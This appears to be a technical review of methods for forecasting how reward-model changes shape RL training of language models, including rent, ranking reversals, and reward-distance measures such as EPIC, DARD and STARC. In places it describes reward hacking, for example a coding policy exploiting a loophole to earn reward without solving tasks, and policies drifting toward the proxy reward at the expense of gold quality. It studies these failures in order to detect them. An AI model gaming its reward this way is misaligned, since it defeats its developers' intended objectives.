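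The effects of deleting different kinds of formatting also don't add up. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the proxy's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, well over twice the sum of the separate drops.

The result depends partly on which features the analysis includes. When the analysis left out length and used one κ for all four priced features, prices explained 69% of the change and the covariance explained 38%. This comparison was unplanned, and its result comes largely from resource lists, which were so rare that a shared κ fits them poorly. With a separate κ for each feature, the covariance explained 81% and prices explained 75%.

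In a stricter test with real upgrades, Wang and colleagues continued training from three of the starting policies, using either the original proxy or one of three stronger reward models. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. The forecast used the κ values from the earlier runs. It correctly predicted all seven directions that were consistent across starting policies, and explained 66% of the change. Adding the other three starting policies later raised this to 74%. The largest error was for the number of headers under the Llama model, which rose by about three times the predicted amount.

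The forecast also worked with GRPO once the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation within the prompt. It then predicted all 22 consistent directions and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for prices.

The estimates of κ were between 41 and 49 in the main runs, far below the 200 that 1/λ would give. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained policies for 400 steps with different values of λ, using a reward model edited to give more reward for headers and list markers. The policies' initial response barely depended on λ. According to the KL formula, cutting λ from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the eventual change in formatting, but the fitted value rose only from 3.9 to 7.4 elements per response. The covariance predicted the direction of the change, but the KL formula overstated its size.

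### Early rankings that later reversed

A change in the number of headers doesn't show whether responses got better or worse. All three upgrades increased formatting and length but also raised the gold reward. To forecast whether an edit would make the proxy less misleading, Wang and colleagues replaced the feature count with rent, so the predictor is the covariance between a response's rent and its change in reward. They measured rent with the original proxy throughout, so results for different edits are comparable.

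In the table, "up" and "down" give the direction of each price change, and the last two columns show the observed change in rent relative to the placebo. The forecasts are covariances without a κ, so only their signs and order can be compared with the observed changes.

| Headers and bold | List markers | Summaries | Resource lists | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
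| up | down | up | unchanged | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| up | down | down | up | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| up | up | up | up | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| up | up | down | unchanged | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| down | down | down | unchanged | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| down | up | down | up | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the edits correctly except for swapping the top two, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Kendall tau of 0.87 over the 15 pairs of edits. By steps 160 to 200, the Spearman correlation had fallen to −0.77 and Kendall tau to −0.60. The edit in the last row had the lowest rent early on and the highest at the end.

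A short trial run would have been misleading too, because the observed rankings at steps 25 and 200 also had a correlation of −0.77. The range across the six edits was only 0.05 standard deviations early on, compared with 0.23 at the end. Almost all of the later increase in rent came from a fall in the gold reward, while the original proxy's scores barely changed.

Some edited models spread their scores more widely, which makes RLOO take larger steps. Wang and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation by equalising the spread and repeating the runs on three starting policies. The correlation was 1.00 early in training and −0.60 late. With GRPO, it went from 0.89 to −0.83.

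Their exploratory analyses link the reversal to how far a policy moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Policies that moved further tended to end with more rent, and the two edits that lowered the price of headers moved the policy furthest. In a further test with equal price rises and cuts, policies again moved further after the cut, but the gold reward didn't fall in proportion to the distance, so distance alone doesn't explain the loss of quality.

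The forecast becomes outdated because the policy's responses change. In the same test, Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance between formatting and the reward change on responses from policies trained for 400 steps. With λ = 0.02, the covariance had fallen to 0.68 times its starting value for the reward model meant to encourage formatting, but had doubled for the one meant to discourage it. With λ = 0.005, it had changed sign for the model meant to discourage formatting, so that model now encouraged formatting relative to the placebo, and they don't know why.

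Rent fell under all three real upgrades. As forecast, it fell most under the Qwen model with 80,000 pairs and least under the Llama model, and this was still true at step 200. The gold reward rose in the same order. None of the upgrades lowered the reward for headers, which fits the explanation above, but three upgrades are too few to confirm it. A random ranking of three would match the forecast one time in six.

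The formula also ranked 13 changes to the training reward from an earlier paper, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, such as length penalties and random checks against the gold reward. Its correlation with the observed change in rent was between 0.91 and 0.99 over 150 steps, though the researchers already knew those results when they designed the calculation. For the gold reward, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.51, so a formula that forecasts rent well may not forecast quality well.

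Predicting what happens late in training probably requires a model of how the policy changes during training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built such a model in *SimHack* for coding tasks with a loophole that lets a policy earn reward without solving the problem. How often the policy used the loophole before training did not determine when the loophole came to dominate its responses. They fitted a simulator to ten complete training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when the loophole would become dominant in a 4-billion-parameter model. Across eight unseen training set-ups, the predicted and observed times had a rank correlation of 0.85. The set-ups differed in features such as the order of the prompts rather than in the reward, so the result doesn't show that the simulator would work for reward edits.

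### Harmless reversals and harmful ties

The link between how a reward model ranks responses and the results of training on it is also weak outside this testbed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4. Variants of the accuracy measure that allow for harmless errors usually did better, but their correlations were also below 0.4.

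This is partly because some reversals have little effect on training. Shang and colleagues show that a response whose reward is below the policy's current average generally doesn't become more likely during training. Reversing the order of two such responses lowers tau but may barely change the trained policy.

An edit can also speed up training without reversing any pair. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The mediocre response is more likely than the best one at the start, so training first moves towards it and then stalls for a long time. Lowering its reward to −1 ties it with the others but leaves the best response on top, and training then moves directly towards the best response. The flip rate is 0 and gamma is 1, although tau-a and tau-b fall because of the ties.

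Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while the other gave a point only for following both. Replacing the first reward with the second creates ties between partly correct and incorrect responses, but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. In some other cases with one easier instruction, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

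### Computing the covariance from the same scores

A developer who has already computed tau and the flip rate has most of what is needed to compute the covariance. Wang and colleagues recommend about 16 responses for each of a few hundred prompts, sampled from the current policy with the settings used in training. Both rewards must be on the scale that will be used in training. For GRPO, that means dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the prompt before taking the difference.

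The developer then needs a count or score for each behaviour of interest, such as length, refusals or the number of headers. Dividing each covariance by the behaviour's standard deviation within the prompt makes different behaviours comparable. The sign of the covariance gives the expected direction of change, but predicting the size of the change requires a κ estimated from an earlier reward change in the same training system. Resampling whole prompts gives an interval for the covariance, as it does for tau.

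The covariance covers only behaviours the developer has chosen to measure. If an edit rewards flattery and the developer counts only headers and words, the covariances may all be close to 0. Tau and the flip rate don't depend on that choice, so they can reveal an unexpected change, provided it reorders some of the tested responses. The developer can also replace the feature count with a stronger judge's score to forecast quality without identifying the behaviours responsible.

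Wang and colleagues advise repeating the calculation at a checkpoint during training, on new responses from that checkpoint. They also recommend tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy, especially after an edit that makes a common feature less valuable. They don't give a KL value beyond which the forecast fails.

The evidence for the method comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy, one set of training prompts, and features that a program can count or delete. The gold reward comes from reward models rather than people. Before relying on the forecast for a larger policy, or for behaviour that is harder to detect than a header, the developer should check it against a past reward change whose effect on training is known.

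## Rewards for sequences of actions: shaping terms and EPIC distance

The rewards compared so far score each response once, when it is complete. A robot, or a language model completing a task through a series of tool calls, can instead receive a reward after every action. Training then maximises the return, the total reward over the sequence. Comparing the old and new rewards one step at a time can suggest that a preference has reversed when the best behaviour is unchanged, and can also miss a real reversal.

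At each step of such a task, the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to a next state s′. This step is called a transition, and its reward is R(s, a, s′). A trajectory is a sequence of transitions. Many tasks also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ.

### Potential-based shaping

A robot that earns a reward only at its goal may rarely reach it by chance, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping never changes the best policy. It gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each transition:

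γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose an agent can go left or right from a starting state, then takes one more step to the end, with no discounting (γ = 1). The new reward adds a shaping term based on a potential of 2 for the right-hand state and 0 for every other state.

| Transition | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Start to right | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Left to end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
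| Right to end | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Total going left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total going right | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A developer who compares only the rewards for the first action finds that left had the higher reward before the change and right has it now, so tau is −1 and the flip rate is 1. But the total rewards for going left and right are still 1 and 3, so going right is the best policy under both rewards.

The totals don't change because the shaping term adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Over a trajectory of T steps, everything cancels except

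γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The start-state term is the same for all trajectories with the same start. The end-state term is 0 if the end state has a potential of 0, and it approaches 0 in discounted tasks that never end. Otherwise, it can depend on the length of the trajectory. With γ = 0.9 and an end state with a potential of 10, this term adds 8.1 to the return of a two-step trajectory and 5.9 to that of a five-step one.

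Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change is safe without further assumptions about the environment, except multiplying the reward by a positive number. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based. For example, if a robot earns 1 point for each step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect points forever by walking back and forth. With a potential-based bonus and γ = 1, each step away would lose the points gained by the step towards the goal.

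Comparing single steps can also miss a change in which route is best. Suppose one route gives rewards of 3 and then 0, and another gives 2 and then 2. Squaring every reward keeps the single-step rewards in the same order, so tau between the original and squared rewards is 1. But the totals change from 3 and 4 to 9 and 8, so the first route becomes the best instead of the second.

### Responses with only one step

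A response that gets a single score is a trajectory with one step, from the prompt to an end state. Shaping adds γΦ(end) − Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. This term doesn't change tau or the flip rate within a scenario, and neither does the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves for each prompt.

This holds only if every finished response has the same end potential. If the end state includes the text of the response, a developer could give longer texts a lower potential. The shaping term would then be a length penalty and could reorder the responses.

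### Comparing whole trajectories

When rewards are given at each step, a scenario should be a starting state and its candidates whole trajectories from that state. The developer adds up each trajectory's discounted rewards under the old and new reward functions, then computes tau and the flip rate on the totals. If the trajectories end at different times or in different states, potential-based shaping leaves the result unchanged only when the end potentials are 0.

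Pooling trajectories from different starts brings the problem back, because Φ(first state) then varies between them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that shaping can give the correlation between returns almost any value. The correlation approaches 1 if shaping lowers all returns from one start by a large amount under both rewards, and −1 if it lowers them by a large amount under one reward and raises them by a large amount under the other.

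When the environment involves chance, two rewards can rank trajectories identically but rank policies differently, because a policy's value is its average return over many trajectories. Suppose a safe policy always returns 4, while a risky one returns 6 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3.5. A new reward that squares these totals keeps the three trajectories in order, so tau is 1, but the risky policy now has the higher average, 18.5 compared with 16. In such environments, the developer should also rank a set of policies by their average return under each reward.

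### How EPIC distance works

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a way to compare two reward functions without choosing trajectories or training a policy.

The first step converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over a random action A and two states, S and S′, drawn independently. The average of R(s, A, S′) is therefore the mean reward for leaving s. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s), it lowers this average by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the part of the shaping that depends on s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

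In the left-or-right example, suppose the old reward is 0 for impossible moves, such as jumping from left to right, and the new reward adds the shaping term to those moves too. If all four states are equally likely to be drawn, both rewards give the transitions in the table the same canonical rewards, which are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and 2 from top to bottom.

The second step computes Pearson's correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and turns it into a distance:

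EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

The coverage distribution determines how much weight each transition gets in the correlation. The choice of distribution matters for the same reason as the choice of candidate responses. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward for a maze that matched the true one except near a rarely visited state, where it was higher than the reward at the real goal. Policies trained on this reward did very badly, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with coverage from random actions and 0.00005 with coverage from an expert policy. With a mixture of the two, the distance was 0.397. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

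*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) applied EPIC where no true reward was available, using human labels of which states achieved the goal. It found that the distance correlated well with the performance of trained policies.

### The regret bound and its conditions

Regret is the return, measured by the old reward, that the agent loses by following the new reward's best policy instead of the old reward's best policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that

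regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖old reward‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖old reward‖ is the L2 norm of the old reward, a measure of its overall size. The theorem requires γ below 1 and finite numbers of states and actions, although a second version covers continuous tasks under a smoothness assumption. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither best policy makes any transition more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. If a best policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

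The bound guarantees that regret approaches 0 as the distance does, but it can be very loose. With ten states, two actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 200. If γ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 20 at any distance. With K at 200, the bound is below 20 only for distances below about 0.0006.

Tau gives no such bound on the loss in return because it ignores the spacing between returns. Swapping the best two of sixteen trajectories gives the same tau whether that loses 1 point of return or 99. EPIC uses both spacing and order, and spacing matters more for trajectories than for single responses because the rewards along a trajectory add up.

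But a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large regret. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies then have the same expected return, so regret is 0 for any two rewards.

### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

The canonical form uses rewards for moves between every pair of states, including moves that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a move that is impossible in training may be possible where the agent is deployed. But a learned reward model wasn't trained on such moves, so its rewards for them may be arbitrary.

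In the left-or-right example, suppose a learned reward gives the new values in the table for the four real transitions and 0 for every impossible one. Every possible trajectory still has its old total, but with equal weight on the four real transitions, the EPIC distance from the old reward is 0.62.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, repair this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD. It uses almost the same formula but draws next states from a model of the environment:

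R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent can reach from s, and S″ is a state it can reach from s′. In the example, if both actions are equally likely and staying at the end gives a reward of 0, then going left from the start gets −1, going right gets 1, and the other two transitions get 0. The old and learned rewards both give these values, so their DARD distance is 0.

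In one of Wulfe and colleagues' experiments, with a simulated robot arm and coverage from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for a reward learned from preferences (0.165) than for one learned by regression (0.182). But policies trained on the preference-learned reward averaged a return of 33, compared with 82 for the regression-learned reward. DARD ranked the two rewards in the same order as the returns, with a distance of 0.050 for the regression-learned reward and 0.064 for the preference-learned one.

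DARD requires a good model of the environment and assumes that the environment won't change much after training. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. They don't prove a regret bound for DARD.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

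In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise both distances. They object that EPIC's bound measures regret relative to the size of the reward function rather than the range of returns the agent can achieve. A reward can be large on every transition even when the choice of policy barely changes the return. They prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret relative to the range of returns.

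Their second objection concerns rewards that depend on a chance outcome. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Every policy has the same expected return under both reward functions, but EPIC and DARD can assign them a nonzero distance. DARD can still depend on impossible transitions, because S″ is reachable from s′ but not necessarily from S′.

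STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes both shaping and this redistribution between outcomes. One version replaces each transition's reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and S′ is the random next state after action a. The result measures how much better the action is than that policy's usual behaviour. In the left-or-right example, with a random policy, the values are −1, 1, 0 and 0, the same as DARD's. STARC then divides each converted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards.

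Skalse and colleagues prove three results for any STARC distance d. First, d is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order. Second, if policy 2 scores higher than policy 1 under the new reward, switching from 1 to 2 lowers the old reward by at most U × d times its achievable range, where U is a constant. Third, there is some switch that does not lower the new reward but lowers the old one by at least L × d times that range, where L is another constant. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

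The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. U and L depend on the environment and the chosen version of STARC, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't translate directly into a percentage loss. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version scaled from 0 to 1 and describes unrelated rewards as about 0.5 apart. With ordinary Euclidean distance, its formula gives 0.71, the same as EPIC at zero correlation.

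| Measure | Differences it ignores | Proven guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau on returns from one start | Shaping with end potentials of 0, and spacing | None on regret | Covers only sampled trajectories |
| EPIC | Shaping and scale | Upper bound on regret | Uses impossible transitions |
| DARD | Shaping and scale | None on regret | Requires an environment model |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and redistribution between outcomes | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret | Applies to one environment |

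In randomly generated environments with 32 states, STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating STARC from samples in a larger environment was less reliable. In a robot-arm task, two rewards that differed only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. Opposite rewards should be 2 apart on this scale. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflated the estimates, although several rewards still came out in the expected order. A developer can measure this inflation by estimating the distance between the old reward and a shaped copy of it, then use the result as a noise floor.

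### Tau for robot rewards

Robotics researchers still use tau to evaluate rewards, but they rank different things. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, ranked whole trajectories by total reward in a simulated task of pushing three blocks into a zone. One learned reward had a tau of 0.61 with the true reward, but policies trained on it didn't get any blocks near the zone. Policies trained on another, with a tau of 0.52, did much better. The first reward also rose at the end of failed attempts. Mattson and colleagues caution that a high correlation can hide errors in a small but critical set of states.

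Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, instead rank the moments within one trajectory. Their model takes two camera images and a description of the goal, and scores the robot's progress. They trained it on pairs of moments from 24 simulated tasks, using hand-written reward functions to decide which moment was better.

On new trajectories, with each task's rewards rescaled to a common range, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. Accuracy was lower for smaller differences, as expected, and also for larger ones. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop at larger differences to moments that look alike but have very different rewards, such as just before and after an object slips from the gripper.

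Tau was much higher on trajectories from expert policies than from random ones. Rewards stay low throughout a random trajectory, so the model has to order moments with nearly equal rewards. Random trajectories still matter because a policy that learns from scratch starts by acting almost at random.

Ties also affected the results. Tau was 0.82 for opening a drawer, a task in the training set, and 0.47 for closing one, which the model had not seen. On expert trajectories alone, tau for closing a drawer was 0.72. The true reward for that task is mostly all-or-nothing and almost always 0 on random trajectories, so there is little order for the model to match.

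It is unclear which pairs these taus cover. *Rewarding DINO* gives a formula that sums over all pairs of moments, but says in the text that tau considers only consecutive ones. The choice can change the result a lot. If the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the predicted scores are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, tau is 0.6 over all 15 pairs but −0.2 over the five consecutive pairs. The formula is probably right, because Krack and colleagues say they used a tie-corrected implementation, and standard ones compare all pairs. The paper links to no code that would confirm this.

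Krack and colleagues reduce the risk from errors in the model's scores by using them as a potential rather than as the reward. The policy earns a reward for completing the task, plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the model's score. If Φ depended only on the true state, a Φ that ranked states badly could slow training but not change the best policy. However, camera images may not show the full state, and Krack and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer applies.
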